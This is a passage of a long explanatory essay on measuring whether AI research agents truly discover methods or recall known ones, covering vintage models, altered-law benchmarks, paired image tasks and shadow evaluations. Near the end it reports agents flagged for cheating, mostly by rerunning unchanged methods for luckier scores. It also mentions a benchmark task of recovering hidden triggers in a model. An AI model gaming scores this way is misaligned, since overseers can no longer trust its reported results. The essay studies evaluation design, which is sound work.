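Evaluators can also leave the model unchanged and remove cues from the task. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) turned the abstracts of 1,214 machine learning papers into problem statements and asked models to propose solutions without looking anything up. An early summary described this as a test of whether models can derive concepts "when stripped of domain-specific terminology". The full paper describes a milder change, in which a model rewrites each abstract to keep the research problem but leave out the solution.

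A language model judged the proposals. The best system produced a feasible and complete solution for more than 70 percent of the problems, but matched the published approach for at most about 19 percent. Mishra and colleagues take this gap as evidence that the models were solving problems instead of recalling answers.

The gap is good evidence against widespread recall of the papers, but it doesn't rule out directional knowledge. A model can propose a well-known method because it has read that the method works on similar problems, and the judge will count this as a success even though the model hasn't rediscovered the paper's method. In one case, the published paper borrowed ideas from neuroscience to make a network's confidence more reliable, while both models proposed established statistical methods. Nobody implemented any of the proposals, so "success" means only that a plan looked sound.

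The rediscoveries are also ambiguous. One problem called for a memory system for hierarchical data, and two models independently proposed the published solution, which places the memories in hyperbolic space, a curved geometry with room for branching structures. Machine learning researchers had used this geometry for hierarchies for years, so a model that knew this could have reached the solution without having read the paper. For many papers, the problem alone will suggest a familiar method, however carefully the evaluator removes the answer.

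Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that some of the papers may have been public before the models' training data ended, so they also asked 20 researchers to compare proposals on newer problems without telling them which came from models. When the researchers had a preference about which proposal better solved the problem, they chose the model's over the published one 73.5 percent of the time. Agreement among the researchers was only fair, and they too judged written plans.

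### Models trained on old text

A model that has never read about a discovery doesn't need to unlearn it. In the talk *Vintage Large Language Models*, Evans proposed training models only on text from before a chosen date, then testing whether they could reinvent later ideas. For example, a model trained on data up to 1989 could be asked to reinvent the web or the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

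In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a vintage model with 13 billion parameters, which they trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931. It was the largest vintage model they knew of in April 2026. They also mention other projects, including Machina Mirabilis, which Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900.

Text dated before a discovery can still contain later information, because a library may record the wrong date or a later edition of an old book may have a modern introduction or footnotes. Levine and colleagues removed suspicious documents with a filter that looks for anachronistic phrases, but talkie still learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. A single footnote could compromise a test of discovery. If an editor of an 1890s physics book remarks that later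 experiments discredited one of its theories, a model learns which theory to abandon, even if the editor doesn't name its replacement.

Leaks can also enter through the tools used to build the model. Levine and colleagues found that modern AI systems for reading scanned pages sometimes insert modern facts into the text. They also used two Claude models to teach talkie to hold a conversation. After this training, an earlier version wrote in modern-style lists, so at least writing habits can pass from a present-day model to a vintage one.

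Some leakage would remain even if every training document were dated correctly. Evans points out that old data has a "shadow of the future" on it, because what people preserve depends on what they care about later. An archive may hold more papers on the line of research that succeeded, and a model could learn to favour that line from the number of papers alone.

Vintage models are also much weaker than current ones, partly because there is so little text to train them on. Evans suggests that a model might need 50 trillion words, nearly 200 times talkie's token count. Text quality is also a problem. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, text from conventional scanning software was 30 percent as useful for training as human-transcribed text, though simple cleaning raised this to about 70 percent.

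A vintage model's failure is hard to interpret. Levine and colleagues gave vintage models examples of Python programs and asked for new ones. All the correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples, such as turning a plus into a minus to reverse a code. A model at this level would probably fail to work out relativity even if the necessary clues were in its training data.

For comparison, Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of the vintage model talkie, using the same design but text from the web. If the twin, whose training data covers relativity, can't solve the problem either, then the test is too hard for models of that size and nothing can be concluded from talkie's failure.

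### Choosing what to show the model

The Einstein test is a proposal for testing AI systems on historic breakthroughs. After developers submitted a system, a committee would choose a breakthrough, such as special relativity, and assemble the knowledge available before it. The system would learn only from this material. It could request experiments, and human assistants would supply the results if scientists of the time could have obtained them. To pass, the system would have to produce a theory equivalent to or better than the historical one.

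Machina Mirabilis is suitable for such a test because its cutoff is before 1905, when Einstein published special relativity. But someone who already knows about special relativity still has to tell the system what needs explaining.

In 1887, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs that the Earth moves through the ether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, and found none. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that many physicists, including Michelson, did not conclude that the ether did not exist. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects shrink as they move through it, which would hide the effect. A prompt that presents the experiment as a reason to doubt the ether therefore gives away a conclusion that many physicists of the time had not reached. Asking for an explanation of time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks, gives away even more, because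 nobody had measured the effect by 1905.

Choosing which observations to show the model can reveal a lot about the discovery. Suppose physicists at the time had 20 puzzling results, and three of them were the key to the new theory. There are 1,140 ways to choose three results from 20, so showing the model only the right three gives it log₂ 1,140, or about 10 bits of information. The agent with 32 ideas gained only 3 bits from knowing that the answer was an optimizer. The comparison is loose, since knowing which results matter is still some way from having the theory, but identifying those results was part of the original discovery.

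An evaluator could show the model all 20 results, or take the list of open problems from a review written before the discovery, when its author could not have known which problems would matter. Letting the model choose its own experiments, as in the Einstein test, also helps.

General relativity, Einstein's later theory of gravity, may be a harder case. Levine and colleagues repeat a question from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover the theory, as Einstein did in 1915. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) uses it as an example of a discovery made with little observational data. If the model made no progress from the data alone, an evaluator might be tempted to add one of Einstein's thought experiments, which would contain much of the idea.

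### What a recent machine learning method would need

An evaluator who wanted a model to forget Muon would have to remove more than its name and update rule, because the model might still know that leading developers had switched to an optimizer that evens out the strengths of its updates. But removing the underlying mathematics as well would take away knowledge that Muon's inventors had. Ideally, the model would keep the mathematics and lose only the reports that the method worked.

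It would be hard to confirm that those reports were gone. The evaluator could ask the model to compare a description of Muon with descriptions of optimizers that never caught on. A preference for Muon could come from leftover knowledge or from good judgment. Models trained before Muon would show how strong a preference to expect from judgment alone, though they may be less capable.

The evaluator would also need to control for damage caused by unlearning. Suppose an agent scores 60 on a task, 35 after forgetting Muon, and 50 after forgetting an equally well-known optimizer that does not help with the task. Then about 10 points of the 25-point drop from forgetting Muon are probably damage, and the remaining 15 are an estimate of how much knowing Muon helped.

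Unlearning also requires access to a model's weights, so outside evaluators can apply it only to open models. The models in the study by Zhao and colleagues had at most 12 billion parameters, and nobody knows whether the method would work on the much larger models behind the best research agents.

It is easier to train a model on text that predates a recent method than on text that predates relativity, because there is plenty of digital text from before 2024. Thomas Wolf, co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggests testing a model on a recent discovery that it should not know about. Any model whose training data ends before Muon became public meets that condition, but these models are poor agents by today's standards. A fair test of current abilities would need a new model, trained on old text with current methods. Evans estimates that a state-of-the-art model might cost more than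 $200 million to train.

The old text alone would not be enough. Developers often train new models on examples written by existing ones, so a model that tends to use Muon could pass on this tendency through its sample programs. The software supplied for the test would also have to predate Muon, since an agent could find the optimizer in a newer library.

To reduce the cost, Evans suggests training one model on text in date order, pausing just before the discovery, and continuing with two copies. One copy would train on the old text again, and the other would train on newer text. Evans warns that this might produce slightly worse models. However, the two would share the same early training, and only one would have been trained on text about Muon. The difference between their scores would still include the effect of everything else the second copy learned from the newer text. A third copy,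 trained on the newer text without any document that mentions Muon or builds on it, would help separate the two effects.

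## Tasks altered so that the known technique fails

An evaluator can create a counterfactual variant of a task by changing it so that a method known to work on the original fails. Unlike unlearning, this doesn't remove the agent's knowledge that the method works on the original task.

An altered task is most useful when paired with the original. The agent works on each version in a separate session with the same instructions, tools and budget, but the known technique fails in the altered one. An agent that follows the evidence should do well on both, while one that relies on what it has read may solve the original quickly and fail the altered version. If an agent fails both, the evaluator learns little about its prior, because the agent may lack the skill to solve either.

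### Original and altered laws

*SCIGAME* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) contains pairs of this kind built from scientific laws, most of them from physics. (This team is different from those behind the speedrun tasks and the forgotten algorithms.) Twenty pairs use historical laws. For example, the period of a pendulum normally depends on its length but not on the mass of the bob. In the altered version, one change makes the period grow with the fourth root of the mass, so a bob 20 times as heavy takes about twice as long to swing. The researchers also list two other changes, a nonlinear transformation and an interaction between length and mass.

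Another 24 pairs use laws from papers that appeared between 30 April and 15 September 2026. Zhao and colleagues also required each paper's first preprint to postdate the models' cutoffs, which avoids the dating problem in FIRE-Bench. Under one of these laws, the temperature at which a mineral deep in the Earth changes its crystal structure rises linearly with pressure. The altered version bends the line but keeps its endpoints, so an agent that measures only the lowest and highest pressures can't tell the versions apart.

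In the harder of two settings, called Discovery, the agent must write the law itself. It works under one of three protocols:

- **Prior-only:** it sees no observations.
- **Fixed:** it receives a preset batch of observations, four in the main experiments.
- **Adaptive:** it chooses its own experiments. Before each one, it states at least two hypotheses, gives each a probability and predicts the result under each. It submits an answer once it is confident enough in one hypothesis.

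The agent's formula then has to predict results for inputs it has not seen. For each prediction, the error is

error = |predicted − true| / (a + λ × |true|)

where a and λ set the absolute and relative tolerance. A run succeeds by the weak standard if no error exceeds 1. The strict standard also requires the exact formula.

Nine models attempted each task three times under each protocol. The table shows their average success rates in Discovery, calculated from the published results for each model. The first figure is exact success and the figure in brackets is success within tolerance, both in percent.

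| Laws | No observations | Four preset observations | Own experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical, original | 30 (49) | 52 (84) | 40 (66) |
| Historical, altered | 0 (0) | 0 (14) | 0.2 (36) |
| New, original | 0 (11) | 17 (52) | 12 (47) |
| New, altered | 0 (0) | 9 (26) | 9 (35) |

In their text, Zhao and colleagues report a larger fall with fixed observations, from 58.6 percent to zero on the historical laws and from 21.3 to 8.9 percent on the new ones. These averages don't match their tables, which give 52.4 percent for the original historical laws, and 17.0 and 8.6 percent for the new ones, where no single model reached 21.3 percent. The pattern is the same in both sets of figures, and the researchers suggest that familiar priors may keep models from accepting altered laws.

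### Strong priors or harder laws

Part of the drop in performance on historical laws comes from models' prior knowledge of the originals. Models wrote the exact original law in 30 percent of runs without seeing any observations, but never did so for the new laws, which they could not have read about.

The altered laws are also harder to work out. A law of the form y = C × aᵖ × b^q has three unknown numbers, C, p and q, and someone who knows the form can find them from three well-chosen observations. If an altered law adds a transformation and an interaction, each with its own strength, it has five unknowns. Four observations can't determine all of them, so even a solver without any prior beliefs would fail. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that four observations are too few for the altered forms.

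The new laws give a rough idea of how much this matters. Altering them reduced exact success by about half, although the models could not have known the original versions. If altering the historical laws had reduced exact success by the same proportion, it would have fallen to about 26 percent instead of zero. But the researchers altered the two groups of laws in different ways, so this 26-point difference is not a reliable measure of the effect of priors.

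GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that reliance on the familiar law is not the strongest model's main problem. When Astra chose its own experiments, its predictions were within tolerance in every run with the original historical laws and in 95 percent of runs with the altered ones. It could not have done this by applying the original laws to the altered tasks, because Zhao and colleagues confirmed that each law fails the prediction test for its counterpart. Yet Astra found the exact altered formula in only one of 60 runs. The researchers note that powerful models tend to fit the data with polynomials, which can predict well without being the true law.

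Altered laws also take more experiments to learn. Successes on the original new laws were most common after 3 to 6 experiments, while those on the altered ones came mainly after 9 to 64. Giving an agent the same budget for both versions is therefore not enough for a fair comparison.

The easier setting, Identification, separates priors from difficulty more cleanly. Here the agent receives one formula that contains both laws:

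prediction = (1 − s) × original law + s × altered law

The hidden value of s is 0 in the original version and 1 in the altered one. A single observation is enough to find it wherever the two laws disagree, because

s = (observation − original law) / (altered law − original law)

Both versions require the same calculation, so a model that follows the data should do about equally well on each.

With four preset observations of historical laws, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra averaged 92 percent exact success on the originals and 91 percent on the altered versions. The other five models fell from 75.7 to 33.0 percent. On the new laws, the same five fell only from 39.5 to 27.5 percent. The larger drop on the historical laws is fairly good evidence that familiarity with them lowered the five models' scores on the altered versions, although a model that struggles with the calculation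 might also answer zero by default.

The fall to zero is mostly due to the difficulty of finding an exact formula for the best models, but prior beliefs seem to explain much of it for the weaker ones. The experiments also have no measurement noise, which in real research could make it easier for an agent to dismiss an unwelcome result as chance.

### Other altered worlds

SciGame's alterations follow those of an earlier benchmark, *NewtonBench* (2025), which has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics. According to *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026), each area has 27 tasks, which combine three levels of difficulty, three versions of the law and three levels of complexity in the surrounding system. The agent has to recover the hidden equation by experimenting on the simulated system. *NewtonBench* tested 11 models and describes their ability to do this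 as "clear but fragile".

NewtonBench alters every target law so that recalling the textbook formula is useless. But with no unaltered laws for comparison, a low score doesn't show whether the agent relied on the textbook formula or would have failed on any law of similar complexity. SciGame allows that comparison because it includes original versions as well as altered ones.

*DiscoverPhysics* (2026) argues that changing the numbers in a standard law leaves the conceptual part of discovery largely untested. Its agents place particles in simulated worlds with unfamiliar forces and watch how they move. This is a stricter test of whether agents can form new ideas, but it makes it harder to construct a matching original task for comparison.

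*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) includes one scene with ordinary physics and 14 basic scenes that each change a law. The ordinary scene can expose an agent that always assumes something has changed, but that agent would be right in the other 14, so the overall score would hardly penalise it.

### Benchmarks for machine learning research

A brief search found no machine learning research benchmark designed to make a known technique fail, though one may exist. The closest candidates vary the task, but not in a way that makes the known technique fail.

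Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) claim in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* that their system resists contamination. It generates tasks by choosing a research area, the parts of a program that the agent may rewrite, and the datasets. The agent develops its algorithm on some datasets, and the evaluator tests it on others that the agent has not been told about. DiscoBench is a fixed selection of these tasks.

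The number of possible tasks is enormous. For an area with m replaceable parts, d datasets and b versions of the underlying program, it is

6 × b × (2^m − 1) × (3^d − 2^(d+1) + 1)

The factor of 6 is three ways of scoring times two kinds of starting code. The second bracket counts the ways to assign each dataset to development, testing or neither, with at least one dataset for development and one for testing. Image classification has four parts and nine datasets, so it alone provides 1,679,400 tasks.

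This variety makes it hard to memorise solutions, and the hidden datasets stop an agent from tailoring its algorithm to the test. But an agent can still use directional knowledge. If it knows which loss functions usually work for image classifiers, it can apply this in every task that lets it rewrite the loss function. Goldie and colleagues found that the three models they tested often failed to implement even well-known algorithms, and that no model consistently beat the standard ones. An agent could therefore raise its score on this benchmark by reproducing familiar methods correctly.

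The researchers describe DiscoBench as susceptible to contamination after publication and plan a private version with datasets that they have not mentioned publicly. They also found that algorithms ranked differently on different datasets, so a popular method will sometimes fail on a hidden dataset. But they mostly chose the hidden datasets at random, not to defeat a particular method.

In other benchmarks, the usual methods still work. The 18 tasks in *FML-bench* (2026) ask agents to improve an established baseline in areas such as privacy and continual learning. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) gives agents related tasks and lets them keep what they learned from earlier ones. It concludes that agents should explicitly test the assumptions they carry over. An evaluator could check whether agents do this by ending each series with a task on which the method that worked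 best on the earlier tasks fails.

Altered reasoning questions are more common. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that models with nearly perfect benchmark scores can do much worse on counterfactual and other unusual questions. These tests don't involve a series of experiments, so they can't show how an agent responds when a favourite method keeps failing.

One likely reason for the gap is that altered machine learning tasks take more work to build. An evaluator can choose any laws for a simulated world, but to build a task in which Muon makes training slower, they have to find a real training problem where that happens.

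### A classifier that flipping ruins

An easier case is image classification, where programmers often flip a random half of the training images left to right. A flipped cat is still a cat, so the network gets extra examples with almost no extra work. A proposed test could make this technique fail if its labels depended on direction.

Suppose an evaluator photographs five kinds of object, such as keys and spoons, from above on a plain table. Each object points to the top or the bottom of the image. The network has to recognise both the object and its direction, which makes ten classes. Flipping the images left to right does no harm, because a key that points up still points up.

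For the altered version, the evaluator rotates every image by a quarter turn, so the objects point left or right. Flipping now turns a left-pointing key into a right-pointing one without changing its label. If the program flips each image with probability r, a share r of the left-pointing keys have the wrong label. At the usual r = ½, the labels contain no information about direction. The network can still learn what a key looks like, but it can only guess which way the key points, so its expected test accuracy is at most about half.

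The quarter turn also solves SciGame's problem of unequal difficulty. The two versions should be equally hard for a network that starts from random weights and treats height and width alike. Flipping images top to bottom is harmless in the altered version, so the agent can use this less common technique to make a similar improvement. The evaluator should not allow networks already trained on ordinary photographs, because they have learned which way up objects usually appear, and this could make one version easier than the other.

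With invented numbers, the accuracy of the network might look like this:

| Version | No flipping | Left to right | Top to bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 85% | 43% |
| Altered | 80% | 43% | 85% |

### Checking the pair

Before testing any agent, the evaluator should train the network in all six ways, each with several random seeds, to confirm that flipping left to right helps in the original, that it fails in the variant, and that the two versions are equally hard without flipping. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 point across seeds, the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard error of √(1/5 + 1/5), or about 0.6 points. A gain of 5 points would be obvious, but detecting a gain of 1 point with 80 percent probability would take about 16 runs of each kind.

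A fall from 80 to 43 percent may be too easy to notice. The evaluator can make the failure subtler by having direction matter for only some images. In the example, flipping lowers the score by 37 points on those images and raises it by 5 on the rest. The two effects cancel when direction matters for about 12 percent of images. At 20 percent, flipping lowers the overall score by about 3 points, which an agent could miss if it ran only one noisy comparison.

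The wording has to be neutral. Both versions should have the same instructions, numbered classes instead of names such as "key, left", and starting code that doesn't flip images. SciGame's instructions say that the world "may differ from familiar laws". This warning appears in both versions, so the comparison stays fair, but the warning makes agents more suspicious than they would be in ordinary research.

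An agent that has worked out the purpose of the test could do well by always avoiding the usual method. To prevent this, the evaluator can pair each altered task with its original, present all the tasks in random order, and give credit for a pair only if the agent solves both. An agent that always flips images left to right then scores zero, as does one that never flips them. The test should also cover several techniques besides flipping. Another pair could involve random changes of colour, which usually do little harm but ruin a task in which colour determines the label.

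### What to look for in the logs

The final score shows whether the agent ended up with a good method, but its logs show how it got there.

| In the original | In the variant | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Flips left to right and keeps doing so | Tries it, sees worse results and drops it | Follows the evidence |
| Flips left to right and keeps doing so | Looks at the images and never tries it | Follows the evidence, and saves a run |
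| Flips left to right and keeps doing so | Keeps flipping despite worse results | Relies on habit |
| Never flips | Never flips | Didn't think of flipping, or distrusts it |

The evaluator should also count how many contrary results the agent sees before it drops the technique. Bayes' rule gives a reasonable standard. Suppose the agent is 95 percent sure that flipping helps. If it does help, a comparison of two single runs will wrongly favour no flipping 10 percent of the time. If it hurts, the comparison will favour no flipping 90 percent of the time. Each contrary result then divides the odds in favour of flipping by nine:

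19 to 1 → 2.1 to 1 → 0.23 to 1

After one bad result, the agent's confidence falls from 95 to 68 percent, and it could reasonably keep flipping. After a second, its confidence falls to 19 percent, and it should stop. An agent that began 99 percent sure would need a third bad result before it should stop.

In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent assigned a probability to each hypothesis when proposing it and again after seeing the evidence. The agent never reversed its view of a hypothesis it had initially considered more than 70 percent likely. Either it gave the evidence too little weight or its confident guesses could have been right. We can distinguish these explanations by giving the agent an altered task, which is designed to make the confident guess wrong.

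The agent's own write-up is a poor substitute for this record. When GPT-5.6 Terra chose its own experiments on SciGame's altered new laws, its explanations scored 0.815 out of 1 on average, but its formulas predicted the results within tolerance in 5.6 percent of runs.

Because the two image tasks are equally hard, the evaluator can also estimate how much the agent's prior matters. Suppose the agent needs three training runs to find a good method in the original task and nine in the variant. The difference of six combines the runs it saved when its prior was right with the runs it lost when its prior was wrong. To separate the two, the evaluator would need a version in which the agent doesn't favour any method beforehand. *PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) takes a related approach in physics by controlling how much prior knowledge the agent receives.

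### Whether the test punishes good sense

One objection is that these tests penalise agents for sensible beliefs. Flipping usually helps, so a competent engineer would try it early, and an agent that refused to try it would do worse on most real projects. Altered tasks are also far more common in these tests than in practice.

An agent should lose marks for ignoring the usual method's failure, but not for trying that method first, which is reasonable. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* describes a simulation in which an agent mistook a folder for a file and blamed the resulting problem on the heating rate. The agent got three errors but revised none of its six hypotheses.

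This distinction works only if the budget leaves room for a wrong first guess. An agent with ten training runs loses little by using two on flipping, but if it has only one, the variant penalizes a sensible prior. The same is true of SciGame's prior-only protocol. An agent that gives the textbook law without seeing any data has made the best available guess, so its score of zero on the altered laws shows only what it believed beforehand.

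The technique should also be easy to implement. An agent whose first version of Muon fails has good reason to suspect a bug and try again, and an evaluator could mistake the retries for stubbornness. Flipping an image takes one line of code. If accuracy collapses, the agent can find the problem by checking that line and looking at a few flipped images with their labels.

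## Research questions with no published answer

An altered task tests whether an agent will give up a technique it has read about. Evaluators can also choose a question with no published answer, so the agent cannot have read which method works. The 33 unpublished idea pairs were a small test of this kind, but the model only had to pick the winner in each pair. Agents have since attempted whole research projects on such questions.

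### Shadowing an unpublished study

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method called shadow evaluation. An agent works on the central question of a paper that isn't public yet, without seeing the paper. The paper's authors then review the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One is about whether changes to a language model's weights can separate, measure and control the traits that make up its persona. The other is about TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data. For this paper, the agent had to design an alarm that warns when such a model becomes less accurate on new data, before anyone has labelled that data.

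Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent system. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, a separate budget for graphics processors, and access to the web. The agents debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. During the runs, the researchers stepped in only to fix a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

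The original authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave the persona paper a 2 and the TabPFN paper a 1. Kirgis and colleagues identify five weaknesses:

- The agents misjudged what a publishable result requires and relied on small or artificial datasets.
- They responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of redesigning their experiments.
- They didn't start again when an approach had failed.
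- They managed their resources badly, and both left more than half of the model budget unspent.
- Over several days they lost track of instructions, such as the page limit.

Both reviewers said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled the reviewers' own early approaches, so coming up with initial ideas was not the main problem. But the persona agent settled on a method after five of its 42 planned hours of exploration. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches, dropped them all within 14 hours and spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that the model's internal signals could not provide a better alarm.

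The TabPFN agent had only six ideas to choose from and more than 100 hours left, so it could easily have gone back to the best of them. It probably would have if it had read that one of the six worked. That would fit the view that knowing what works makes agents more persistent on published questions, but the evidence is weak because Kirgis and colleagues did not give the same agent a published question for comparison.

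### The limits of two cases

Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate. If an agent could write an acceptable paper half the time, it would still fail both tests a quarter of the time. However, neither paper came close to acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent system. This agent found a real dataset but used up its $3,000 in just over two days, and its paper had many of the same faults.

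The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The task also required a paper, so the agents could not just report failure. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and this view could have influenced the design. They plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

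They say the original authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising paths, but the wording favours some directions. The persona question asks for changes to the weights and describes the main alternative, steering the model's internal activity, as flawed. The TabPFN question lists four special properties of these models and describes a detector that doesn't use them as "leaving signal on the table". The writers had already done the research, so their questions can reveal which directions are promising even when the answers are unpublished.

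In the TabPFN case, the guidance may even have done harm. The agent tested several of the model's internal signals, and the reviewer confirmed from his own experience that they don't work. The alarm the agent finally recommended used only the model's predictions, and the reviewer thought it repeated published methods.

### Agents that retrain models to behave better

In the Anthropic study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten problems with measurable results. Each problem was an alignment failure, meaning unwanted behaviour by a model, such as deception or sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, looking for ways to retrain a small open model. Each attempt could use one graphics processor for about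 30 minutes.

Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated

share of the gap closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

where the baseline is the score before retraining and 1 is a perfect score. They combined the shares with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve even one of the benchmarks.

For all ten failures, the best method also improved the score on another benchmark that the agents never saw. But the retrained models all scored lower on a test of following instructions. The study's check on general abilities could miss drops of up to about 11 points.

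Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with AI safety experience, covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea but could not test or revise it. On all seven failures, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because only the agents could learn from results. They also point out that the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it benefits from luck. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best would on average score about 2.6 standard deviations above its true value. Humans proposed about four ideas per failure, and the best of four would on average score about 1 standard deviation above its true value. Real differences between the methods would make this bias smaller.

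### How new the winning methods were

No paper had reported which method would work best on these models and benchmarks, but researchers had already published ways to reduce failures such as sycophancy and jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues also deliberately supplied this knowledge by having four other agents survey the literature before each search and write a recipe for each method they found.

The agents mostly proposed methods similar to ones that had worked before. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on an approach published in 2023. For power seeking, 95 percent used preference optimization, a standard method that trains a model to favour one answer over another.

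The winning methods also resemble published ones, at least in the cases Chen and colleagues describe. The winning method for deception uses consistency training, an existing technique that teaches a model to give the same answer with or without pressure from the user. The agent added pairs of examples that differ only in whether a statement is true. The best human idea also used consistency training. The winning method for sycophancy combines two known techniques by training the model to imitate a copy of itself whose internal activity has been steered away from sycophancy.

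Language models rated the novelty of the methods from 1 to 100, where 40 is roughly the boundary between a close variant of published work and a more substantial adaptation. The winning methods scored 39 for sycophancy and 42 for power seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. When the researchers allowed only proposals that a model rated as surprising, the winners' novelty rose to 64 and 66, and these methods did at least as well on the benchmarks. In simulated conversations, however, the more novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. The agents can therefore find less familiar methods that work, but they tend not to look for them unless forced to.

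One experiment gives a rough idea of how much the literature helped. On sycophancy, agents without internet access closed 29.4 percent of the gap when they had the survey and 20.7 percent when they didn't. Each figure comes from a single run, and results varied across repeated runs by more than this difference. The agents without the survey could also use whatever they had learned in training.

Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Giving an agent a human idea differs from giving it the winning idea, because nobody knew whether the human ideas would work.

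### Competition problems

*MLRC-BENCH* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) uses problems from research competitions and scores agents on measured performance instead of on matching a paper. A score of 0 means the agent did no better than the organisers' simple starting method, and 100 means it matched the best human entry. The table shows the highest score reached by any of five models from 2024 and early 2025, each with eight attempts.

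| Competition problem | Year of the competition | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Learning new image classes from a few examples | 2022 | −1.1 |
| Predicting rainfall from satellite images | 2023 | 47.5 |
| Making a model forget training data | 2023 | 6.2 |
| Recommending the next product | 2023 | 3.0 |
| Merging language models | 2024 | 5.0 |
| Recovering hidden triggers in a model | 2024 | 39.9 |
| Locating actions in videos | 2024 | 0.8 |

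These problems were all public before the benchmark appeared. Zhang and colleagues argue that contamination is less likely because the winners' code may not be public. But they note that most academic competitions require the top teams to submit reports on their solutions. Such a report could give a model directional knowledge.

They suspect that something similar explains the rainfall score, since solutions based on U-Net, an image-processing network from 2015, are easy to find online. The paper they cite for this competition describes its 2022 edition, so at least some of the approaches had been public for a while. The rainfall score also raises the best model's average from 3.7 on the other six problems to 9.3 on all seven.

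The scores show no consistent trend by date, and the oldest problem has the lowest score. This is weak evidence about leakage because there are only seven problems and they differ greatly in difficulty. For example, the high score for recovering triggers is partly due to a starting method that was little better than guessing.

### When a standard technique solves a new question

When a research question has no published answer, an agent can't already know the outcome but can still know the related literature, as with the 33 idea pairs. Suppose nobody has tried Muon on a new kind of network, and an agent tries it before other optimizers because it worked on other networks. The agent is using directional knowledge, but a human researcher would make the same choice, and both could be wrong.

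Scores on unpublished questions better predict how an agent would do in real research. Suppose a popular technique works on 60 percent of new problems. An agent that always uses it would succeed on 60 percent of unpublished questions, and at the same rate in real research on similar problems. It would succeed on every published question that was chosen because the technique worked. For the same reason, new speedrun records by agents are fair evidence of research ability, even when the ideas behind them come from papers.

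A high score on questions with no published answer doesn't show that an agent can invent anything. An evaluator could compare the agent's score with the score from applying the field's most common technique to every question. If the agent does no better, it has probably contributed little beyond choosing the obvious method.

### Why such tests are rare

Research is difficult to judge when its question has no agreed answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that alignment research can contain systematic errors that both people and agents miss, so a wrong result may look convincing. Experts also disagree with each other. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, which reached different decisions on about a quarter of them. The reviewers in their own study knew the questions unusually well, but such reviews take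 days, which is one reason the study covered only two papers.

AI reviewers are cheaper but may not be reliable enough. In the shadow evaluations, the agents' AI reviewer never accepted a draft, but both papers were bad, so this doesn't show whether it would have recognised a good one. Zhang and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.06) between how innovative a language model considered a solution and how well the solution performed. Measuring performance avoids this problem, but only when success can be reduced to a number.

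The answers also don't stay unpublished for long. The persona paper became public after the experiments ended, so the training data of later models may include its findings. Publishing the agents' logs can also reveal what works. Kirgis and colleagues withheld the detailed logs for the TabPFN task because the task's paper was still unpublished. Zhang and colleagues plan to keep adding competitions and to retire old ones once models do well on them.

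### A protocol for benchmark reports

Evaluators could estimate how much an agent gained from published outcomes by reporting the agent's final score together with its predictions, the number of trials it needed, and a comparison between published and unpublished questions.

Before running any experiment, the agent should list the ideas it is considering, rank them and give each a probability of working. The evaluator then stores the list where the agent can't change it. Chen and colleagues similarly had each agent describe its method and reasons in a short paper, which the system froze before training began. Those papers cover only the chosen method, whereas a ranked list would also record the alternatives.

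The evaluator should then count trials until the first success, with both terms defined in advance. A trial might be one training run, and a success might be an improvement that holds up with several random seeds. Repeated runs of the same method should count as trials. Of the 39 methods that Chen and colleagues flagged for cheating, 26 involved rerunning an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. If an agent runs out of budget, the report should list the run as unfinished, because leaving it out would make the agent look faster than it is.

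The agent should work on published and unpublished questions of similar difficulty. Both sets should come from the same kind of source and pass the same selection rules. For instance, if the published questions come only from accepted papers and the unpublished ones from all submissions, the published set will contain more successes. An older model whose training data ends before any of the answers came out can help check the match, because it should need about the same number of trials on both sets if the two are equally difficult.

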